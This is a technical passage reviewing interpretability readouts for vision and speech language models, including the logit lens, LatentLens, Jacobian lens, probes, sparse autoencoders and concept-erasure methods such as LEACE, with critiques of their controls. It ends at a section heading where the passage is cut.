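Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5 on 170 photographs, each with an object covering roughly a sixth of the picture, and counted how many patches on the object had its class name as their top token. For each photograph, they took the layer with the highest share of such patches. That share averaged 23.7%, and the average layer was 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%, at around layer 25 of 29.

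These percentages probably understate how much can be read from the patches. A patch on the sweater that decodes to "cross" correctly describes the pattern, but "cross" is not a class name. Neo and colleagues also found "look" and "gaz" (presumably "gaze") on a child's face, and Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" on a picture of a switch. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether any of the top five words fitted the patch. By that looser standard, the logit lens succeeded at 24% of image positions, averaged over 15 models and all layers, compared with 68% for a readout based on the hidden states of real text.

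Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph inflates the score, because the choice uses the right answer. Choosing a single layer using one set of photographs and scoring it on another would remove this advantage. The advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the exact class name would rarely rank first among tens of thousands of tokens by chance.

Guesses from the surroundings are harder to exclude. A patch next to a plate and a fork might decode to "table" regardless of what it shows. For their ablation experiments, Neo and colleagues covered each object with noise and discarded any photograph in which LLaVA still named it. Decoding the patches after covering the object in the same way would show whether they still produce its name.

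*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take such guesses seriously. The researchers computed the main directions along which the vectors of caption text vary. In the early and middle layers of the vision-language models they studied, image states lay largely within the space spanned by these directions. But removing the leading directions from the image states made simple classifiers better at telling which objects were present, in every layer. On average, it also more than halved how often a model shown a dining table mentioned absent objects that usually accompany one, such as a cup.

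Saini and colleagues' results show that the leading directions interfere, which is weaker than their conclusion that these directions carry no information about the picture. Still, an image state can resemble text partly because of traits that captions generally share, so researchers need to check the decoded words against the particular picture.

### From speech units to words and back

Sternberg and colleagues' models have both words and numbered speech units in their output vocabulary, so the lens can show whether a state decodes mainly to text or to speech units. In the Llama-based model, the states at speech positions decode mainly to speech units in layers 0 to 2, to text between layers 2 and 25, and to speech units again in layers 26 to 28. When the input is written, the states decode to text throughout.

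The difference in vocabulary size alone could produce much of the middle stage. There are 500 speech units and about 128,000 text tokens, so if the lens returned noise and spread its probability evenly, text would receive more than 99% of it. Sternberg and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with only the 200 most probable tokens and saw the same pattern.

This check removes the contribution of thousands of tiny probabilities, but it can't detect an arbitrary ranking. On average, 200 tokens drawn at random from the combined vocabulary would include fewer than one speech unit. A more direct control would be to decode random vectors of the same size as the real states and see how much text they yield.

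For each word, the score takes the highest text probability at any of the word's positions and, separately, the highest speech probability. Both can be close to 1 in the same layer if one position favours text and another favours speech, so the curves don't show what share of the positions favour text.

Speech units decoded from the early layers are also less informative than they seem. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and of a small OPT model, the top token was often the input token. If a speech model does the same, its early layers would yield speech units because those were its input. Repeating the input can't produce a transcription, though, because the input contains no words. The text decoded from the middle stage often matches what the speaker said, which is the best reason to take that stage seriously.

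### How generous the search is

To test this, Sternberg and colleagues wrote 282 short prompts with one obvious completion, covering things such as capitals, colours, opposites and simple sums, and had a synthesiser read them out. Their score is the share of words that the lens recovers:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\ell,\; i \in S(w):\; y_w \in \text{Top}_k(p_i^{\ell})\big]$$

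$D$ is the set of spoken words, $S(w)$ the positions belonging to word $w$, and $y_w$ its written form. A word counts as a match if $y_w$ is among the top $k$ tokens at any position in $S(w)$ after any layer. In the Llama-based model, 61.9% of words matched with $k = 10$ and 37.2% with $k = 1$.

A word with six positions in a 28-layer model has 168 chances to appear in a top-ten list. Those lists could hold up to 1,680 different tokens, about 1.3% of the vocabulary. Random lists would rarely include the right word, but many of the model's lists may include a common word such as "the" whatever the speaker says.

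Sternberg and colleagues also searched fewer positions. The table gives Recall@10 for three models, with the share of training tokens that came from mixed speech and text:

| Positions searched | Llama, one third mixed | Llama, two thirds mixed | Qwen, one third mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any in the word | 61.7% | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Last quarter | 38.6% | 27.8% | 14.7% |
| Last only | 33.9% | 24.6% | 9.2% |
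| First only | 9.2% | 5.8% | 1.8% |

Searching only the last position reduces the Llama score to just over half. It also misses real cases, because when the lens found a word in a given layer, it found it at only one or two positions 82.2% of the time.

Every row of the table still counts a hit in any layer. To measure how long words last, Sternberg and colleagues counted consecutive layers from the first hit. Most words recovered in the top ten dropped out within a few layers; 37.7% stayed there for at least five layers and 17.3% for at least ten. Because the count starts at the first hit, it can miss a longer run that follows a stray early hit. Scoring each layer separately avoids this problem, and those scores peak in the later middle layers and fall sharply near the output.

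### Common words and plausible words

The main control for word frequency is a set of distractors. For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues drew 20 other words of similar frequency in written text and scored them the same way, over the same positions and layers. The distractors had as many chances to score well as the spoken words but scored far lower, so neither frequency nor the number of chances explains the result.

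But the distractors exclude every word that occurs in the test prompts, so a word could count as recovered when only its category was. If the lens returned a list of countries for "The capital of France", "France" would count as recovered and a distractor such as "engine" would not, even if the model had represented only that a country name would come next. Scoring each capital prompt for a country it doesn't mention, such as "Japan" for the France recording, would show how much of the score comes from the category.

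The result also holds for natural speech. On 2,100 utterances from seven collections, all three models scored higher than on the synthesised prompts. The Llama model trained on two thirds mixed data rose from 49.0% to 57.7%, and the Qwen model from 32.9% to 40.8%. Five of the seven collections also appear in the list of training data, which might have raised the scores. But the other two, VCTK and Flickr8k, scored above the average on another of Sternberg and colleagues' readouts, so training on the same collections is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

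### The present word or the next one

Language models learn to predict the next token, so a word decoded at a given moment may be a forecast. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives an example from a model that can listen and speak at the same time. As the user said "explain their pros and cons", the intermediate layers decoded to "pro" during "their", to "and" during "pros", and to "con" during "and". All of these match the sentence but come a word early, so a score that ignored timing would count them as transcription.

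Sternberg and colleagues therefore scored the next word separately. In the Llama-based model, it reached the top ten during the current word in 23.9% of cases, compared with 61.9% for the current word. The difference between a word's first and last positions is more telling, with the lens recovering only 9.2% of words at the first and 33.9% at the last. If the model mostly inferred each word from the ones before it, the word should already be readable at its first position. The gap therefore suggests that hearing the word matters, although the researchers note that some of it may come from brief silences and badly placed word boundaries.

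Recordings of single words give better evidence, since they offer no sentence to predict from. "White" first decodes to "why", "Pakistan" to "pack", and "lime" to "lie" and then, wrongly, to "line". These intermediate words follow the sound rather than the spelling, since "white" begins with "whi", not "why". A model seems to have little reason to predict "line" without context, but a listener could easily mistake "lime" for it. Sternberg and colleagues present these as exploratory observations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

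A pair of recordings that differ only in the country's name would make the test systematic. A prediction made from the earlier words should be the same in both, so a different readout at the name must come from its sound. The positions before the name also need checking, because encoders such as Whisper process a recording in both directions, so the vector for one moment can contain information about later sound. An apparent prediction of "France" might therefore come from the sound of the name itself.

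The answer was readable at the last word of the prompt in 41.6% of cases, although the speaker never said it. But Sternberg and colleagues did not find that the spoken words consistently appear before the continuation. The two may overlap, so these models need not complete a transcript before they begin to answer.

### Token precision in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Billa asked the reverse question. Instead of checking how many spoken words the lens recovers, he took the top token at each position and calculated what share of these tokens occurred anywhere in the transcript. The results for 1,000 utterances were:

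| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 |

Text clearly becomes more readable towards the end of both models, but it is uncertain how much of that text is transcription, because the measure ignores where a token appears and Billa reports no control for token frequency. If the lens returned "the" at every position, any sentence containing "the" would give a perfect score. Scoring each readout against the transcript of a different utterance would show how much of the precision comes from common words alone.

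Ultravox's best result comes from layer 31, which is either the last layer or the second to last. At that depth, the lens roughly shows the model's prediction of the next token. One of Billa's examples looks like such a prediction: for a sentence containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the decoded text was "the House of Commons in July". "In July" is an unlikely mishearing of "on April", but a natural continuation of the sentence. The jump from 0.174 to 0.342 over the last few layers may therefore reflect a finished prediction rather than a clearer transcript. To predict "Commons", though, the model must already have recognised something like "House of".

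Billa links Ultravox's higher precision to its closer agreement with a transcription pipeline. The comparison is shaky because he decoded only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio, including those of the written instruction. Tokens decoded from the instruction are unlikely to appear in the transcript, so they could lower Qwen2-Audio's precision. Even if he had measured both models the same way, two models would be too few to establish a connection.

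### Which training makes speech readable as words

Sternberg and colleagues trained a series of Llama-based models to find out where the readable words come from. All had the same architecture and the same number of training steps. The researchers varied whether a model started from Llama's pretrained weights or from random ones, and whether its data included interleaved sequences, which switch between speech and writing within a sentence. The table shows how often the lens recovered the current word:

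| Starting weights | Training data | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (official model) | One third interleaved | 37.2% | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Pretrained | One third interleaved | 32.7% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Pretrained | Two thirds interleaved | 27.3% | 49.1% | 65.0% |
| Pretrained | Five sixths interleaved | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.0% |
| Pretrained | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.2% | 3.8% | 18.9% |
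| Pretrained | Speech only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.0% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| Random | One third interleaved | 0.0% | 2.2% | 15.6% |

The first row is a model released earlier, and the second is the researchers' own version of it, which is the fair baseline for the other rows. The result falls from 48.8% in that baseline to 3.8% without interleaving, and to 2.2% when training starts from random weights. In this set-up, the effect therefore needs both interleaving and pretrained weights.

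Interleaving could help because, wherever a sequence switches from speech to writing, the model has to predict a written word from the speech before it. This rewards connecting speech with upcoming written words, so it is less surprising that the next word is readable from the hidden states than that the current one is. It is still surprising that the model learns to transcribe, because it never sees a transcript of a word it has just heard.

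The result for models trained from random weights is weaker evidence because they saw at most about 1.3 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3.2 had already been trained on trillions. These models may lack readable words because they had barely learned the language.

The collapse between two thirds and five sixths interleaved data is odd. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving leaves too little pure speech and pure text. But there was only one model at each setting, so it is hard to tell a real threshold from a bad training run. They also used only the logit lens for this comparison, so the five-sixths model might still represent the words in directions that the output matrix doesn't pick up.

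The last column shows why the choice of $k$ matters. With the top 30 tokens, a randomly initialised model appears to recover a quarter of the spoken words, though none of them ranked first. The random model with interleaved data matched the next word more often than the current one (21.4% against 15.6%), which suggests that the matches come from common words among the top tokens rather than from the speech. Reporting several values of $k$, with distractors for each, makes such matches easier to spot.

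Sternberg and colleagues then compared word recall with factual knowledge across their models. A model passed an item if it gave a true spoken sentence, such as "The color of a banana is yellow", a higher probability than the same sentence with a wrong answer. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.70 for current-word recall (p = 0.0053, which corresponds to about 14 models) and 0.65 for next-word recall.

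The models differ in text pretraining and interleaving, and a correlation of this size would also arise if these improved both abilities separately. Sternberg and colleagues treat the correlation as an association and say that none of their readouts establishes causal use. They leave it to future work to strengthen a model's internal transcription and measure whether the model then retrieves more facts.

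## Readouts that do not depend on the output layer

In the first layers of Qwen2-Audio, the logit lens recovers almost none of what the speaker said. At layer 0, only 0.2% of the tokens it returns occur in the transcript. But a simple classifier that Billa trained to spell out the speech from the same states recovered about half of the characters.

The logit lens misses any word that an early state encodes in a direction the output matrix doesn't read. Other readouts avoid this problem by comparing the state with something other than the output matrix, but they introduce new ways to detect words that the state doesn't encode.

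### Looking up the nearest text state

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, compares image states with states that real text produces. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions of picture regions through each backbone and stored states from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token in each layer. To read an image patch, the method finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's state, a measure that compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. Each stored state comes with its description, so a patch of a tower can match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The match can come from a different layer than the patch's state.

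For nine of the 15 models, the researchers paired each of three backbones with each of three image encoders and trained only the connector between them. In almost all nine, LatentLens gave a fitting word for 60% to 85% of patches at every layer, while the logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers. In models built on OLMo, the gap nearly closed in the layers near the output, where the logit lens reached 60% to 80%. LatentLens gave a fitting word for only 33% to 35% of patches in two larger released models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

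These percentages depend on a lenient judge. GPT-5 received the picture with a box around the patch and its neighbours, and could accept any of the five words if it named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. The judge agreed with the researchers' annotations in 84% of 1,020 cases, but this does not show that the standard is strict enough, because people applying it will accept the same loose matches.

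Krojer and colleagues showed how much this matters in a side experiment, where they trained a connector only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The judge still accepted words for about 38% of patches, but they were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". "Upper" may be a fair reading of a model trained on positions, but "background" suits part of almost any photograph. A connector that had barely begun training on captions scored about 12%, but this is not a reliable floor, because a model can evidently score three times as high without naming anything in the picture. Showing the judge each patch's words with a different photograph would directly measure how often it accepts words that fit regardless of the picture.

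Every patch also has a nearest neighbour, however distant. In the middle layers of some models, the nearest-neighbour similarities cluster at 0.15 to 0.2 and at 0.35 to 0.4. The researchers suggest that the lower cluster may contain background patches. Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent the readout from assigning text to patches that resemble none.

A model may describe a picture poorly even when its patches are readable. With Llama 3 as the backbone, LatentLens found fitting words for 77% of patches when the encoder was DINOv2, which was trained without text, and for 62% when it was SigLIP, which was trained with text. But captions from the DINOv2 models averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with the other two encoders. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words they found affect a model's output.

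They did find that image states at the input most resemble text states from the middle of the backbone, often layer 8 or 16. In the nine models with frozen backbones, the image states then change little. Their cosine similarity to their starting point often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text states it falls below 0.4 by layer 4. So finding the same word at layers 1, 4 and 8 of such a model is closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

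Comparing with text states also helps to distinguish the current word from the next one. For a picture of written text, LatentLens returned "couch" where the word "couch" appeared, while the logit lens returned "potato". Training a tuned lens on image positions did not solve the problem. In the model where the logit lens had worked best, the average share of readable patches fell from 34% with the logit lens to 25% with the tuned lens. We would expect this if the final predictions at those positions are a poor training target.

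### Following a state through the later layers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) kept the output matrix but put an estimate of the later layers in front of it. Suppose we nudge the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ and record how the final state at position $j$ moves. For small nudges, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian relates the two movements. It differs from one context to the next, so their Jacobian lens uses an average over many text prompts $x$, each with $n$ positions:

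$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \ge i}\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right]$$

The readout then applies the usual last steps to the converted state:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Unlike the matrix in the tuned lens, the Jacobian includes effects on later positions, so it can pick up a word that the model holds for later use. This makes it useful for speech and images, where the prediction at a position may be unrelated to the answer.

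*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the two lenses on text prompts in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. For each of 203 words, it measured the cosine between the directions the two lenses use to detect that word. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, which means the directions were almost unrelated there, and rose to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

The averaging can also hide words that are present in the model's states. At the position of a country's name, the Jacobian lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 on. For words in antonym and translation tasks, it ranked the word only about 200th at layer 4. The states did contain those words, since copying in the whole state from a prompt with a different word usually changed the answer to match. Words with more dictionary meanings tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues explain that an average over contexts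 keeps only a word's consistent effects, and the effects of "flat" vary between sentences. Questions about capitals therefore suit this lens unusually well, so success on them is weak evidence that it would work on ordinary vocabulary.

### Adapting the Jacobian lens to pictures

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to vision-language models, estimating the Jacobian from pictures with questions and answers. The plain average causes trouble here because image positions outnumber the rest. If a prompt has 576 image positions, 20 for the text and 10 for the template (the formatting tokens around the text), the image positions receive 95% of the weight. Huang and Wang instead average within each group first and then give the three groups equal weight:

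$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{i \in P_c}\;\sum_{j \in Q,\; j \ge i}\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $c$ runs over image, text and template, $P_c$ is the set of positions in group $c$, and $Q$ contains only text positions. The set $Q$ excludes image positions because the model outputs nothing there, and hundreds of such terms would obscure the effects on the text. A second version of the lens traces derivatives back through the connector into the image encoder, so it can read words from states that the backbone hasn't yet processed.

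Even with balanced weights, the readout at image positions kept returning the same tokens, such as "photo" and "image", whatever the picture showed. A photograph of a bicycle did contain "bicycle", but far down the list. Huang and Wang attribute this to a large component that the states of all pictures share. They compute the average state $\mu_\ell$ over a set of ordinary photographs and subtract it before reading:

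$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell(h^{\ell} - \mu_\ell))\big)$$

The subtraction also makes better mathematical sense than using the whole state, because a derivative describes the effect of a change, such as the difference between this photograph's state and an average one.

But the result now depends on the reference photographs. If most of them were taken outdoors, an ordinary kitchen may decode to "indoor" mainly because of that choice. The normalisation also scales the difference back to a standard size, so a picture that barely differs from the average will still produce a confident-looking list of words. Repeating the readout with a second reference set, and with a blank image, would expose both problems.

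Huang and Wang averaged Qwen3-VL-8B's image states for each of 128 photographs of single objects and looked for the object's name in the average. The name became easier to read towards the end of the encoder, stayed readable through the connector, became harder to read at the start of the backbone, and became easier again in the backbone's later layers. They gave the model no question, so the name can't have come from one.

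Readings taken after the question need more care. In a question about a skateboarding move, the correct word "grind" ranked first at the last position before the answer when the model was given the photograph. With a blank image and no description, it still ranked ninth in the vocabulary. A top-ten criterion would have counted the word as visual information, although it could only have come from the question.

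### Training a probe

The classifier at the start of this section is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label from hidden states. The label can be anything, even something the vocabulary has no convenient word for. Billa's probes could also estimate loudness and pitch from the hidden states at every depth he tested, so both backbones carry information about sound as well as text.

His character probe applies one linear layer to each state and outputs a letter or a blank. It then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, which turns "c-aa-t" into "cat". Training with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up the probabilities of every sequence that reduces to the right transcript, so nobody has to mark when each letter is spoken. The score is one minus the character error rate. A second probe ignores order and predicts only how often each character occurs in the utterance,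 scored by the share of variance it explains ($R^2$). Billa trained both on 80% of 1,000 utterances and tested them on the rest:

| Layer | Qwen2-Audio, characters in order | Ultravox, characters in order | Qwen2-Audio, character counts | Ultravox, character counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
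| 31 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio's encoder performs speech recognition before the backbone begins, whereas Ultravox builds text inside the backbone. The first two columns fit that account, but the character counts support it much less. At layer 16, the models differ by a factor of seven on characters in order but hardly at all on character counts.

The number of positions per second may explain some of the discrepancy, because the CTC probe can output at most one character per position. English speech runs at very roughly 15 characters a second, and Qwen2-Audio has 25 positions a second for them. If a connector left only ten positions a second, the probe could recover at most about two thirds of the characters, even if each state held a whole word. To compare models fairly, one would need to make the probe predict either several characters per position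 or whole words.

Billa's control shows that a low probe score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the text. He ran the same probe on Whisper, a speech transcription model, and recovered between 16% and 26% of the characters, depending on the layer. Either Whisper holds most of the text in a form that a linear classifier can't separate, or it computes the spelling later. The same explanations could account for Ultravox's 0.03.

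High scores are ambiguous too, because the probe learns from the labels. A hiss usually corresponds to the letter "s", so a linear classifier could learn some spelling from states that represent only sound. Training the same probe on the sound features that enter the encoder would show how much spelling it can learn from sound alone. Homophones such as "sail" and "sale" offer a sharper test, because a probe that spells each correctly in context must be using information beyond the word's sound.

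### Dictionaries of text features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a state into a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. It learns the dictionary without labels, by compressing and reconstructing a model's states. Researchers then describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it with a single trainable matrix. They left Gemma unchanged so that they could apply existing autoencoders, trained on its text states, to its image states. For each layer, they measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the image states, how many features it activated, and whether the features' descriptions matched the picture. To test the descriptions, they discarded features that activated on more than 5% of the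 pictures, then asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three most active remaining features matched the picture.

All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image states are misaligned with the backbone's language features before that point. This seems to contradict LatentLens, which found fitting words for image states from the input onwards in a very similar set-up.

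The two results are compatible if early image states resemble text states from later layers, as Krojer and colleagues found. LatentLens finds these matches because it searches all stored layers, while the layer-2 autoencoder misses them because it contains only features of layer-2 text. Vector length could add to the mismatch, because image states in Krojer and colleagues' models were often ten to a hundred times longer than text states. Greater length increases squared reconstruction error but doesn't affect cosine similarity. Rescaling the early image states and passing them through the autoencoder for a middle layer would test both explanations together.

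An autoencoder has an advantage over nearest-neighbour search because it usually reconstructs a state poorly if the state resembles no text, so the researcher knows not to trust the features. But the feature descriptions can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. A feature described as "bicycles" may respond to something broader, such as thin metal parts, and only pictures would reveal this. The test also scored whole pictures, so a feature that fired on a patch of sky could count as a match for a dog elsewhere in the scene.

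### Readable evidence and wrong answers

Any of these readouts may find the right content in a model that still gives the wrong answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens. They asked two vision-language models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, then examined the questions each model got wrong. They called an error a utilization failure if the states at the image positions contained enough evidence for the right answer. Otherwise, the model had failed to represent the evidence.

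The VELens probe starts with the logit lens, so it can miss information that the output matrix doesn't decode. For a yellow car, it checks how often "yellow" outranks other colours at the patches on the car, and a small classifier combines the results from all layers. Another classifier checks whether the patches contain evidence of the car itself. The probe found both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

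An imperfect probe will sometimes report evidence that isn't there. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues make the relevant object harder to see, for instance by blurring it, and run the probe again. Let $M = 0$ mean that the probe finds nothing in the original picture, and $M^- = 0$ that it finds nothing after the change. The true share $\mu$ of errors with usable evidence then satisfies

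$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M^- = 0 \mid \text{error})}$$

The published lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. If they come directly from this formula, the probe still indicated evidence in about 31% of LLaVA's errors after the blurring. Some of that evidence may have survived the blurring, which would make the bound conservative.

The bound holds only if the probe reports evidence no more often in states that lack it than it does after blurring. Objects with typical colours could break this assumption. If the states identify a banana but contain no information about its colour, "yellow" may still outrank "red" because bananas are usually yellow, and the probe will wrongly report evidence of colour. Blurring hides that the object is a banana, so this false positive disappears and the correction does not account for it. Restricting the analysis to objects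 in unusual colours would avoid this problem.

An intervention gives the estimate some independent support. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't. Shahgir and colleagues' results with squiggles are also consistent with this, since comparing the models' hidden states matched the squiggles far more accurately than the models' own answers did. A model could therefore hold readable evidence and answer without using it. We can't tell from these errors how often the same evidence decides the correct answers.

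### What agreement between readouts adds

| Readout | Data it needs | Layers it covers | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Mostly later ones | A likely next word |
| LatentLens | Unlabelled text; 1% of the full bank gave similar results | All | A generic word that suits most pictures |
| Jacobian lens | Unlabelled prompts, or pictures with questions and answers | All, but weak early on for words with many meanings | A guess from the context, or a product of the reference set |
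| Linear probe | Labelled examples | All, with a new probe for each | A label predicted from something correlated with it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of hidden states from text | Those with a trained autoencoder | A feature with a misleading description |

Agreement between readouts is most useful when they fail for different reasons. In the early layers of Gemma-3-4B, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens read nearly unrelated directions, so a word that both return is unlikely to be a quirk of either. Near the output they become almost the same measurement, so their agreement there adds very little. VELens and the logit lens can't confirm each other, since one is built from the other.

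For the spoken question about the capital of France, the result would be convincing if the Jacobian lens returned "France", the nearest text state came from a sentence about France, and a probe trained on different sentences identified France. All three readouts should change to Japan when the recording names Japan instead, and should stop identifying the country when silence replaces its name. The states would then almost certainly encode the country.

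A concept that can be read from a model's activations may still play no part in its answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma written prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They could read "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and again at the last position, just before the model answered "Austin". Replacing the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases. The model did not use the copy at the last position.

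## How concept erasure removes text information

Swapping hidden states between prompts can show that a model does not use a readable copy of a word, as it did for "Texas" at the last position. Another test is to delete the copy and see whether the model's answers change. Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as amnesic probing and used it to test whether BERT, a text model that predicts words from their context, relies on grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

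A drop in accuracy after erasure doesn't establish that the model relies on the erased property, because almost any change to the hidden states does some harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) therefore describes the method as four checks. First, the researcher uses a probe to confirm that the hidden states contain the property. Second, the researcher erases the property and measures the model's performance. Third, removing the same number of random directions should do less harm. Fourth, giving the property back as explicit labels should restore most of the lost performance. If it doesn't, the erasure probably destroyed other information too.

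For the spoken question about the capital of France, the property to erase would be the country, and the test works only if the eraser removes information about the country and very little else.

### Repeated projection and the damage it does

Elazar and colleagues erased the categories with iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in 2020. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the label and flattens the states along the direction it uses. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, each state $h$ becomes

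$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

The old classifier now fails, but a new one can usually predict the label from another direction. The researcher repeats the two steps until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

This can require removing many dimensions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated the BERT experiment with 18 grammatical categories. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed to remove only 17.

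The two methods also did the most harm at different layers, iterative projection at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8. Because iterative projection removes hundreds of dimensions, its peak may only reflect where BERT is most sensitive to damage, not where the categories matter most. Classifiers detect the categories most easily in BERT's earlier layers, so here too information is easiest to read at a different layer from the one where it matters most.

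Mean projection, which two groups proposed in 2022, needs no trained classifier. For each class $i$, it computes the difference between the average state of that class and the average of all the others, $w_i = u_i - u_{\text{rest}}$, and projects out those differences. This removes at most one direction per class.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT with none of the words hidden, so the unmodified model got 94.1% of them right. The table shows its accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets:

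| Method | Dependency role (41 classes) | Fine part of speech (45) | Coarse part of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three labels, iterative projection did less harm than random removal, so its large drops are not evidence about grammar. It removed 779 directions for dependency roles and 765 for fine parts of speech. The standard BERT-base model has 768-dimensional states, so if this was the model, the random control removed nearly all the information in those states.

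Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation. But mean projection and LEACE should both remove all linear information about the label, so mean projection's extra seven-point drop on dependency roles probably comes from removing other information. LEACE is the better choice when the size of the drop matters.

The restoration check is less convincing than it looks, because the added labels could have masked other damage from LEACE. Adding the correct labels after LEACE brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8%, above the original 94.1%, so the labels evidently gave BERT information it didn't have before.

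### Deriving LEACE

Belrose and colleagues first prove that a linear predictor can predict a label better than a constant guess only if the average state differs between classes. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing each state with the average of its class never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the class averages are equal, this replacement makes every state the same vector, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

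The eraser therefore has to make the class averages equal. Let $X$ be the state and $Z$ the label, written as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking the class. The averages are equal exactly when the covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ between states and labels is zero. A linear map $P$ changes this covariance to $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$, so $P$ must send every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero.

Many maps do this, including the one that deletes the whole state. LEACE picks the map that moves the states least:

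$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$$

For states with mean zero, the solution has three steps:

1. Whiten the states by multiplying them by $W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is their covariance matrix. This gives every direction a variance of one and removes all correlations.
2. Project out the directions that covary with the label, which are now the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$.
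3. Unwhiten the result by multiplying it by $W^{-1}$.

Together these steps give

$$P^* = I - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. (If the states don't vary at all in some directions, pseudo-inverses replace the inverses.)

To see why this is the smallest edit, choose axes in the whitened space so that the first few cover everything related to the label. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened ones, with weights $W^{-1}_{ij}$. An eraser replaces these weights with new ones, $A_{ij}$. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the mean squared change in coordinate $i$ is just

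$$\sum_j \big(A_{ij} - W^{-1}_{ij}\big)^2$$

The constraint sets $A_{ij}$ to zero for the axes related to the label. LEACE leaves the weights on the other axes unchanged, which is the best choice.

The result is optimal among affine maps, which multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant. EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, later derived the smallest edit among all functions of the state, not just affine ones.

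### A case in two dimensions

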